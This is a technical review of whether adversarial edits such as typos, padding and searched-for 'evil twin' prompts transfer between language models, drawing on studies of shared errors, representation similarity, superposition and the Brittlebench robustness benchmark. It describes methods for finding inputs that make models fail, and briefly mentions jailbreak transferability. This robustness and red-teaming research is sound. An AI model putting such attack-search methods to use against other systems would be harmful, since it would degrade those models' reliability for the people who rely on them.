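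When two unrelated models both answer a question wrong, they may choose the same wrong option more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 70% of errors, another 20% and the last 10%, the models will agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 33% if they chose at random. People may find the same option tempting, so agreement of 60% is only weak evidence of shared training data.

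Models from the same company agreed more often, by two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even across companies, which Kim and colleagues see as a sign that newer models may be converging. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this agreement. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of questions, and good models are marked down for answering them correctly. Those questions would account for a sixth of the errors of a model that scores 70%, but half of the errors of one that scores 90%.

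Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better baseline for chance agreement. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, which largely removes the effect of tempting options. They also measured how differently two models write by testing how well their answers to unrelated prompts compressed together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity in meaning. The link is modest and could come from training data, later fine-tuning or other causes.

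Newer models also share errors, but the published figures may overstate how much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. They report that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this figure is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, it would be 100% whenever only one model failed, and would average 67% when two models chose wrong options at random. They also found that models grouped by ability more than by company, but this is partly because capable models agree when they are right. Two models that each score 90% must agree on at least 80% of the questions.

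*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and lists overlapping training data as one of several untested causes. This correlation is not by itself evidence of a shared flaw, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters picked probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the outcomes were "yes", their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

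On multiple-choice tests, a preference for certain answer letters can also look like shared ignorance. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After overall ability was accounted for, the largest pattern followed the answer letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small Llama model. Hardly any pattern remained when Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation.

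Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to testing whether a common origin matters. They had 15 open models from five families judge true and false statements. If two models accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

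Researchers trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its representations. With one kind of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model has an error rate of 20%, these correlations imply shared error rates of 9.8% and 8.2%, respectively. The measured rates were 9.8% and 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, models from different families shared slightly more errors than models from the same family (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

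Models in a family often have similar tokenizers and training data, so these similarities seem to add little to the number of shared errors. But all five families probably learned from much of the same web text, and we can't tell by comparing them how much the shared text contributes.

### Shared errors and shared reactions

These studies all used questions without harmful edits, so they don't directly show whether the same edits fool different models. An edit can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the model answered the original question correctly, so it can't do this to either model on a question both already get wrong.

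Two models can make identical errors on clean questions and still have almost nothing in common in how they react to typos. Suppose both fail on the same 100 of 1,000 clean questions, and a set of typos makes each of them fail on 45 of the other 900. If the typos affect each model independently, we would expect the models to share only about 45 × 45 ÷ 900 ≈ 2 of these new failures. Conversely, two models with no clean errors in common could fail on the same 45 edited questions.

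Tieman and Markou mention a similar distinction from ecology. Species that do the same job in an ecosystem protect it best if they react differently to a disturbance such as a drought, and their behavior in normal conditions isn't enough to predict those reactions. In their own experiments, Tieman and Markou measured shared errors only on unaltered questions.

Language models may make similar mistakes without being sensitive to the same wordings. Models often share wrong answers, but the ones that Cao and colleagues tested agreed only slightly more often than chance on which paraphrases of a request worked badly. This comparison is loose because the two findings come from different models and tasks.

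Shared errors may still help explain which wrong answer models give after an edit. If a typo hides a key word and leaves two models with no clear best answer, both may choose the wrong option that most models tend to pick.

A direct test would take questions that both models answer correctly, apply several edits of the same kind to each question, and check whether the same edits make both models fail.

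## Does transfer require models to be alike inside?

Two models can fail on the same edited prompts without processing text in similar ways, since different methods can produce the same output. Some researchers argue that transfer only requires models to respond similarly to the edits, while others trace it to a shared internal structure. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from images or artificial tasks, so applying it to typos requires some care.

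### Gradients that point the same way

The simplest account of transfer uses only gradients. If g is the gradient of the target model's loss, and δ is a small edit to the numbers in its input, the harm is approximately g · δ. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use this approximation to work out how much harm carries over. An attacker who can move the input a distance ε does the most harm to the source by moving it along the source's own gradient. That edit does this much harm to the target:

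harm to the target ≈ ε × (length of g) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A direct attack on the target would do harm equal to ε × (length of g), so cos θ is the fraction of that harm that transfers.

Suppose the source's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (5, 0). Both have length 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. An edit of length 0.1 along the source's gradient is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the source's loss by 0.5 and the target's by 0.3. If the target's gradient were (10, 0) instead, the cosine would still be 0.6, but the target's loss would rise by 0.6. An edit can therefore raise a fragile target's loss more than the source's, even though the target is no more similar to the source.

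Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on small classifiers for handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, they trained the source and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks transferred better when the source's gradient was better aligned with the target's. Simpler classifiers made better sources because their loss depended less on which examples they were trained on. The straight-line approximation works well for such small models.

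This explanation fits larger networks less well. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the gradients of two networks often point in quite different directions, and can diverge further as an attack takes more steps. An edit that starts out harmful to both networks may therefore end up working mainly on the source. Language models pose another problem. Janiak and colleagues found that their output hardly changes at first and then jumps, so the gradient at the clean prompt may not reveal the jump.

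Aligned gradients also can't explain why random typos do harm. A small step in a random direction is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so the average harm should be about zero. But four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K by 4.5 points. Aligned gradients can explain, at most, the transfer beyond the harm that random typos do.

### Edits that come in whole letters and words

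A typo changes whole characters, so it can't move a model's input along a gradient in small steps. Each language model also has its own embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token, and often its own tokenizer, so two models' gradients generally can't be compared by the angle between them.

Even if there were, the cosine could mislead, because a typo changes only one or two words. Suppose a prompt has three words, each scored by how much disturbing it harms the model's output. The scores are (5, 2, 2) for the source model and (4, −3, −3) for the target. The cosine is only 0.24, yet an attacker who can disturb one word by a fixed amount would choose the first word for either model, and the attack would transfer fully. Transfer of a single typo depends more on both models being sensitive to the same word than on their having similar sensitivities across the whole prompt.

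A more useful measure compares the harm that a list of possible typos does to each model. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of harms. If the relationship is roughly linear, the typo that hurts the source most should do this much harm to the target:

expected harm = average harm to the target + ρ × z × (standard deviation of harm to the target)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen typo's harm to the source exceeds the average. Random typos would do the average harm to the target, so any harm beyond that is excess transfer. With 100 candidates whose harms follow a bell curve, the worst is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Harm to the target is measured as the fall in the log probability of the correct answer. If ρ is 0.3 and this harm has a standard deviation of 0.4, the excess is 0.3 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. This cuts the probability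 of the correct answer by about a quarter, in addition to the effect of a random typo.

For tiny changes in random directions, ρ equals the cosine between the gradients, so it extends the same account to text. The correlation of 0.11 between models' rankings of paraphrases, from Cao and colleagues' results, is a figure of this kind. Researchers can measure ρ from the models' answers, without examining their internal representations.

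### The same function through different representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that harmful inputs can transfer perfectly between two networks with different representations. They start with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

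f(x) = w · φ(x)

They build another network by transforming this representation with a matrix Q that has an inverse. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), and its weights are Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so an edit to the input harms both equally. But a disturbance d added directly to the representation changes the original network's output by w · d and the other's by w · (Qd), which are usually unequal. The table shows a small example in which Q swaps two numbers.

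| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (3, 5) | (5, 3) |
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Output after an input edit that changes A's representation to (1, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| Output after adding (−2, 0) to the representation | 1 | 3 |

Gupta and colleagues then ask how much of the harm carries over when Q is a random rotation or reflection. The most harmful disturbance of a given length points along w, or directly against it if harm means a lower output. The share of its effect that reaches the other network is

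R = w · (Qw) ÷ (length of w)²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction. It averages zero, because the disturbance is as likely to help the other network as to harm it. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2 ÷ πH). With H = 4,096 dimensions, that is √(2 ÷ 12,868) ≈ 0.012, so the transferred effect is typically about 1.2% of the original.

Under the paper's formula, quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves the average size of the harm, a much slower decline than the exponential one the paper describes. The chance of substantial transfer does fall exponentially. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that R is above 0.1 or below -0.1 is less than three in a billion.

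These networks are an extreme case. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation, and real networks also differ in what they compute. The proof assumes that two models agree on every input, but two language models may agree on most clean prompts and still disagree on misspelled ones. For typos, the proof therefore supports only the claim that they will transfer between models that respond alike to misspelled text, however different the models' representations are.

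### Ten image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues tested the argument on ten image classifiers, which they trained with the same design and photographs but different random seeds. All reached about 95% accuracy. They then took 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They applied the change either to the pixels or to the representation at one of four layers. Each search targeted one, three, five or seven of the networks at once.

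Changes to the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on those used in the search, or slightly less well. Changes to the representations mostly failed on new networks, even when the search had used several networks or allowed larger changes. Some changes at the earliest layer tested did carry over, possibly because the networks' representations hadn't yet diverged much.

The pixel changes may have been too large for a fair test. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit let each pixel move by a quarter of the range, which could make any network misclassify the picture. This is less of a worry because only one particular wrong class counted as a success, but random changes of the same size would have been a useful control.

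The failures inside the networks could also have a mundane cause. Networks trained from different starting points use different positions in the representation for the same purpose, so the 17th number in one network needn't have anything to do with the 17th in another. Adding the same list of numbers to both can therefore have different effects, much as the same keystrokes produce different text on keyboards with different layouts. Two networks could hold the same information, with the same relationships between its parts, and still fail this test.

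### Two ways of being alike

Gupta and colleagues' measurements on language models illustrate the difference. They compared 13 versions of one small Llama model, which differed in the amount of further training and the data used for it, and also compared independently developed models. For each pair, they calculated the cosine between the two models' representations of each of 100 texts, then took the average. This cosine compares the numbers position by position. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among the texts within each model and so ignores rotations.

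| | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent models therefore look completely different by one measure and almost identical by the other. We would expect this if they arranged texts in the same way but used different coordinates.

However, 100 texts are too few to trust the high CKA scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that scores of this kind rise when representations contain many numbers and the sample is small, even if the two sets of representations are unrelated. For random representations with 4,096 numbers each, 100 texts give a CKA of 4,096 ÷ (4,096 + 100) ≈ 0.98. Real representations vary in fewer independent ways, which lowers this baseline, but we can't tell by how much from the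 scores alone.

### Are models becoming more alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. If they are right, and if similar representations cause transfer, a typo that fools one model should be more likely to fool another when both are among the strongest models than when both are weak.

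Gröger and colleagues argue that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Wider models get higher scores for the reason just given. Deeper models do too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 30 layers and the other has 40, the reported score is the highest of 1,200. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so they no longer matched across the two models, repeated the whole procedure, and used the resulting scores as the baseline.

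After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, such as CKA. It remained for a measure that checks whether an item's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in the other. The distances between those neighbours did not show the same agreement.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and depends only on which items are close, while measures such as CKA are global and also depend on numerical similarities. They therefore added a global measure that ignores the exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted how many links two models had in common. This measure also rose with model capability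 after the correction. Requiring the distances to match weakened the agreement, both locally and globally.

How much it weakened depends on how strict the requirement is. You and colleagues give each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| ÷ τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, after scaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1 but less than 0.01% when τ is 0.01, the setting that the paper calls moderate. Poor agreement at that setting rules out nearly identical distances, but not roughly similar ones.

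These results are only indirect evidence about typos, because they describe how models arrange ordinary inputs, while transfer depends on how models respond when someone edits an input. In Gupta and colleagues' proof, Q can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which can change the distances between items, and even which items are neighbours, without changing the output. Two models could therefore score badly on all these measures and still be fooled by all the same inputs.

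### When features overlap

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that attacks transfer between models because the models are alike inside. A network often has to represent more concepts, or features, than its representation has numbers. It can do this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. With three features and two numbers, for example, the directions can lie 120° apart. Raising one feature by 1 then lowers the network's reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this by making many small changes to seemingly irrelevant features that add up to a wrong answer.

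Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Small networks had to compress the input into fewer numbers than there were classes before choosing a class. The researchers could recalculate the correct answer after every edit to the input, so they could exclude edits that changed it, which is much harder with synonyms.

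In these linear networks, the most harmful edit depends on the difference between the wrong class's direction and the right one's. It changes each input in proportion to how much that input's direction overlaps with this difference. An ordinary gradient search found edits close to this prediction, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many numbers as classes, so that directions did not need to overlap, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

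To test transfer, the researchers varied which inputs tended to be active together in the training data, then compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data.

| Training data | Similarity of feature arrangements | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs vary independently | Low | 5% |
| Inputs linked in pairs | Intermediate | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes tend to be active together, in a fixed circular order | Nearly identical | 98% |

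The networks in the 5% result also learned the same task from the same kind of data, with over 95% accuracy. Shared data and good performance on ordinary inputs were therefore not enough to make harmful edits transfer.

But the experiment can't separate similar internals from similar functions. If vᵢ is the direction for input i and wⱼ is the direction that the network uses to read class j, the score for that class is

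zⱼ = Σᵢ (wⱼ · vᵢ) xᵢ

The overlaps wⱼ · vᵢ are therefore also how much each input changes each class's score. Together, they fully determine this network's output for any input, so networks with the same overlaps must respond alike to every edit. Gupta and colleagues' argument therefore predicts the same rise in transfer.

Stevinson and colleagues also prove that two networks have the same best input edits if a rotation turns one's feature directions into the other's. This fits Gupta and colleagues' proof, since a rotation is one of the transformations that can leave the function unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues' proof therefore requires the feature directions to have the same lengths and the same angles between them, but not the same numbers in the same positions.

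In image classifiers, overlap explained much less unless the researchers forced it by adding a narrow layer before the final choice between ten classes. They compared the pattern of each attack with the pattern predicted from the overlaps, and the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-number layer also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to 59%. These experiments support the idea that overlap is one source of weakness, and Stevinson and colleagues say it is sufficient to cause weakness but not necessary.

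### Are features less mixed than researchers thought?

Superposition was also the leading explanation for neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, an early image classifier that researchers often studied. Cammarata instead attributes the apparent mixing to flaws in the model's design and weak research tools, and offers the essay as a working hypothesis about networks in general. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the essay claims that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

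Other work partly supports this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the same neuron can contribute to unrelated facts at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

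None of this removes the overlap that Stevinson and colleagues describe, which is between directions in a representation, not between the functions of single neurons. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions for different tokens must overlap, even if each neuron has only one function. A harmful edit might also activate combinations of features that rarely occur in ordinary text, and a low rate of mixing in ordinary text wouldn't rule that out.

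Neurons with clear meanings would still make models easier to compare. Researchers could check whether "yar" fails to activate neurons related to time in several models, or whether each model misreads it differently. They would have to follow many neurons at once. In inneratom-ai's tests, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

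### Garbled prompts that other models follow

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, studied almost the reverse of a typo attack, prompts that seem like nonsense to a person but make a model behave as if it had read a sensible request. They collected 100 of a model's responses to an ordinary prompt, then searched for a different string of tokens, which they call an evil twin, that would make those responses as likely as possible. Their search worked much like Gan and colleagues' search for typos, but it replaced whole tokens.

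They found 100 evil twins using Vicuna and gave them to other models. GPT-4 then judged whether each response answered the original prompt.

| Model | Not at all | To some extent | Faithfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Llama2-7B | 7 | 28 | 64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

These prompts may work on quite different models because they are still partly readable, rather than because the models read nonsense in the same way. The search started from a readable prompt suggested by GPT-4, and useful words often survived. The twin of "Describe the star formation process." still contains "of stars", and the twin of a request for two ways to aerate soil contains "aerate soil". A person could roughly guess the original requests from these twins. Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna, which fits the idea that a capable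 model can work out a request from fragments, whether or not it resembles the source model.

Melamed and colleagues tested whether the strange tokens matter by replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed a model's behaviour more for evil twins than for ordinary prompts, so many of the strange tokens seem to have an effect. But the test doesn't show that they have the same effect on other models. A better control would give the other models only the readable words, or those words mixed with random tokens.

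In another experiment, Melamed and colleagues started from arbitrary tokens instead of readable text. They used the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. Prompts found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but prompts found on smaller models transferred worse to larger ones. Yuan and colleagues found a similar imbalance between BERT and older classifiers. If this imbalance is real, a single similarity score for two models can't explain it, because the score is the same in both directions. Part of the imbalance may come from the measure, which divides the mismatch on the new model by the mismatch on the source model. If the search worked poorly on large models, the mismatch on the source would be high, and prompts found there would look more transferable.

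### Do the two views conflict?

The two views are compatible because transfer doesn't require models to have the same numbers in the same positions. Gupta and colleagues show that two models can share every harmful input without sharing coordinates. Stevinson and colleagues show that models with the same geometry share their most harmful inputs, even if their coordinates differ. Each result holds for the networks in that study, and in both cases the harm transfers because the models respond to inputs in the same way.

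So transfer doesn't require models to be alike inside, although similar internals may be the usual reason they respond alike. Separately trained models have no particular reason to agree on strings they have rarely seen, such as "object ve", unless they have similar features or similar ways of repairing misspelled words. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that similar representations predicted the transfer of another kind of attack, and that training models to have more similar representations increased transfer. However, their method trained one model to imitate another's answers, so it probably made the models respond more alike too.

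Similar representations don't guarantee transfer either, because two models could use identical representations differently. Suppose both represent a prompt as (3, 5), but one computes its output with the weights (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). An edit that changes the representation to (1, 5) lowers the first model's output from 3 to 1 and leaves the second's at 5. The networks in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task didn't have this problem because the output weights they learned for each class pointed in nearly the same direction as their representation of that class.

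### A test with typos and synonyms

Researchers could start by measuring how similarly two models respond to random edits. They could take a few hundred questions that both models answer correctly and apply the same 50 typos to each. For every typo, they would record how far the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer falls in each model. They would calculate the correlation ρ between the two models' drops separately for each question, so that questions that are borderline for both models don't create a false link. They could then run a separate search for typos that harm one model and test whether ρ predicts excess transfer to the other.

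To test whether similar internals also matter, researchers would need one pair of models that respond alike but differ inside, and another pair that are alike inside but respond differently. For the first pair, they could train a model with a different design to imitate the source model's answers, including its answers to questions with random typos. For the second, they could copy a model, briefly train the copy to cope with misspellings, and check that its representations of clean text had stayed close to the original's. If typos found by search transferred within the first pair but not the second, similar responses would be the better explanation for transfer.

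A more direct test would use the change that a typo causes in the source model's representation of a question. Researchers could find the rotation that best maps the source's representations of clean prompts onto the target's, apply it to that change, and add the result to the target's representation of the clean question. If this harmed the target more than adding the unrotated change or a random change of the same length, the models would share a weakness in the geometry of their representations as well as in their answers. If the two representations had different numbers of dimensions, researchers would need a more general transformation than a rotation.

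Tests with synonyms would need one more safeguard, because an edit that changes what a question asks can look like transfer if several models change their answers. People would answer the edited questions without seeing the originals, and the researchers would keep only the questions whose correct answer stayed the same.

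## Are current models still this sensitive, and what reduces it?

By 2024, many researchers saw sensitivity to wording as a basic weakness of language models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the evidence for this view. Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, such as capitals, spacing and separators, and found that accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between two formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues collected over 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing an instruction could change which models scored best. Larger models didn't seem to do better. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation between wordings was 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

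The 76-point gap was the largest in its study, so it wasn't typical. The best recent models' scores drop far less when the format changes, but typos still lower them by several points.

### What Brittlebench found

Much of the recent evidence comes from *Brittlebench*, which Romanou and colleagues revised in October 2026. They applied 15 edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The edits fall into four groups:

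- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, delete common words such as "of", or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text gives the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the words, the sentence structure or both.

The edits didn't come from a search, but the typos are dense because each word has a 50% chance of getting one by default. The table shows how many points each model lost to the worst edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

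| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits harmed every model by a similar amount, while padding harmed the smallest model in the table much more than the others. Paraphrases had little effect on any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues mention that this may be because GPT-4o made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language.

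Of the word-level edits, runs of up to ten spaces lowered Claude's score the most, while typos lowered it by 4.3 points. The settings suggest that the spaces could fall inside words as well as between them. If so, the result fits with Gan and colleagues' search, which selected extra spaces more often than any other typo. The average loss across all six word-level edits was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5.

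Every edit outside the padding group lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. Even spaces around punctuation marks did so, though they lowered Claude's by only 0.2. It is hard to see why such spaces would hurt GPT-5 more than five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. Perhaps the padding runs and the clean run differed from the others in some way unrelated to the edits. If that difference explains about 3.6 points of each of the other runs' losses, typos account for only 5.7 of the 9.3 points GPT-5 lost, which is much closer to Claude's loss.

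Romanou and colleagues also checked whether the four riskiest edits left the questions answerable. GPT-5 compared 2,400 edited questions with the originals and found only five that had lost essential information. Three experts checked a smaller sample and mostly agreed. But both GPT-5 and the experts saw the original question, which makes a garbled one much easier to read. For a question with half its words misspelled, a better test would have been to ask people to answer it without seeing the original.

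### Difficulty and wording

Brittlebench also measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. A model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the variance of these scores splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within each question

The first part is large when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large when the answer to the same question depends on the wording. Here is an invented example with four questions in four versions:

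| Question | Clean | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The model gets nine of 16 answers right, so the total variance is 0.563 × 0.438 = 0.246. The average variance within questions is 0.109. Wording therefore accounts for 0.109 ÷ 0.246 = 44% of the total, and difficulty accounts for the rest. Romanou and colleagues call wording's share the brittleness score.

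They found that wording accounts for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude and GPT-5. A model can have a high brittleness score and still be accurate. If the model in the example got 15 of the 16 answers right, its score would be 80%, because its one error would be on a question it answered correctly in other wordings. The score also depends on the choice of edits, and harsher edits would raise it for any model.

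Over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA came from wording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now understand these benchmarks about equally well, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing seems a likelier explanation for GPQA, which is hard for small models. If a model guessed afresh on each of 15 versions of every question, its brittleness score would be about 93%, even though no wording would be better or worse than another.

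### How much do rankings change?

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that includes any change, even two nearly equal models swapping places. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, were less than two points apart on average on clean prompts.

Rank correlation measures how much the rankings changed, with 1 meaning that two rankings are identical. In a ranking of six models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers it to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, most edits gave average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, so the rankings typically changed by a few such swaps. Padding with quotation marks lowered the correlation to 0.67 and padding with line breaks lowered it to 0.63, which are substantial changes in ranking. The comparison did not include Claude or GPT-5.

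### Newer models and longer reasoning

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. They also gave GPT-5 minimal reasoning, so they treat its results as a lower limit on how well it can handle edited prompts. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on a comparable set of edits.

Reasoning seems to help only a little. Three word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step and by 2.8 points when it didn't. The edits also lowered the scores GPT-5 gave the reasoning for coherence and completeness.

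GPT-5.4 is the newest model with results for both high reasoning effort and no reasoning. In the comparison of recent models, random typos lowered its scores more with high effort than with no reasoning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that long reasoning amplifies early misreadings, but they used only 100 questions from each of four datasets, too few to be sure that reasoning made things worse. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 11 points to mistyped letters, while the older Llama 3.3 70B lost at most about one. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.4 is so much worse at handling typos than Llama, so chance or differences in the test may have contributed.

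Prompt format can still greatly change a recent model's answers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a legal task on which GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time when the prompt contained worked examples. With a simpler prompt without them, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time, close to the correct share of about half. Removing examples is a larger change than swapping a synonym, but it didn't change the question.

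Fluent paraphrases have much less effect. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote patients' messages for the same cases. The choice of writer changed average accuracy by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. A different system prompt raised accuracy from 53.2% to 58.9%, but it also left out the definitions of the urgency levels and asked for advice instead of a label, so this doesn't test wording alone.

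### Is the scoring at fault?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates that varied the instruction and answer format. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities a model gives to the permitted answers. Hua and colleagues instead let the model write an answer and had another model judge whether it meant the same as the correct one.

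On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% with the usual method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so those rankings were still unstable.

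Rule-based scoring can also work well if it accepts different forms of the right answer. On maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. This supports the argument, since the instability disappears when the rules are less rigid.

However, individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. People marked answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions were answered consistently right or wrong. The other 27% changed at least once, and rigid scoring couldn't have been the cause because people did the marking. If about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the average hardly moves. Hua and colleagues have shown that templates affect benchmark scores less than earlier studies suggested, but a person who asks one question can still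 get a different answer by rewording it.

Their argument also doesn't cover typos, because the questions stayed the same. But it casts some doubt on Leidinger and colleagues' finding that "commentary" lowered OPT 30B's score by 16 points, since they scored the model by which permitted answer it ranked highest.

The objection still partly applies to Brittlebench. It avoids comparing probabilities by letting a model write freely and reading the letter in a marked answer field. But a correct answer outside that field seems to get no credit. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing between four or five options would have given at least 20%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the program could read.

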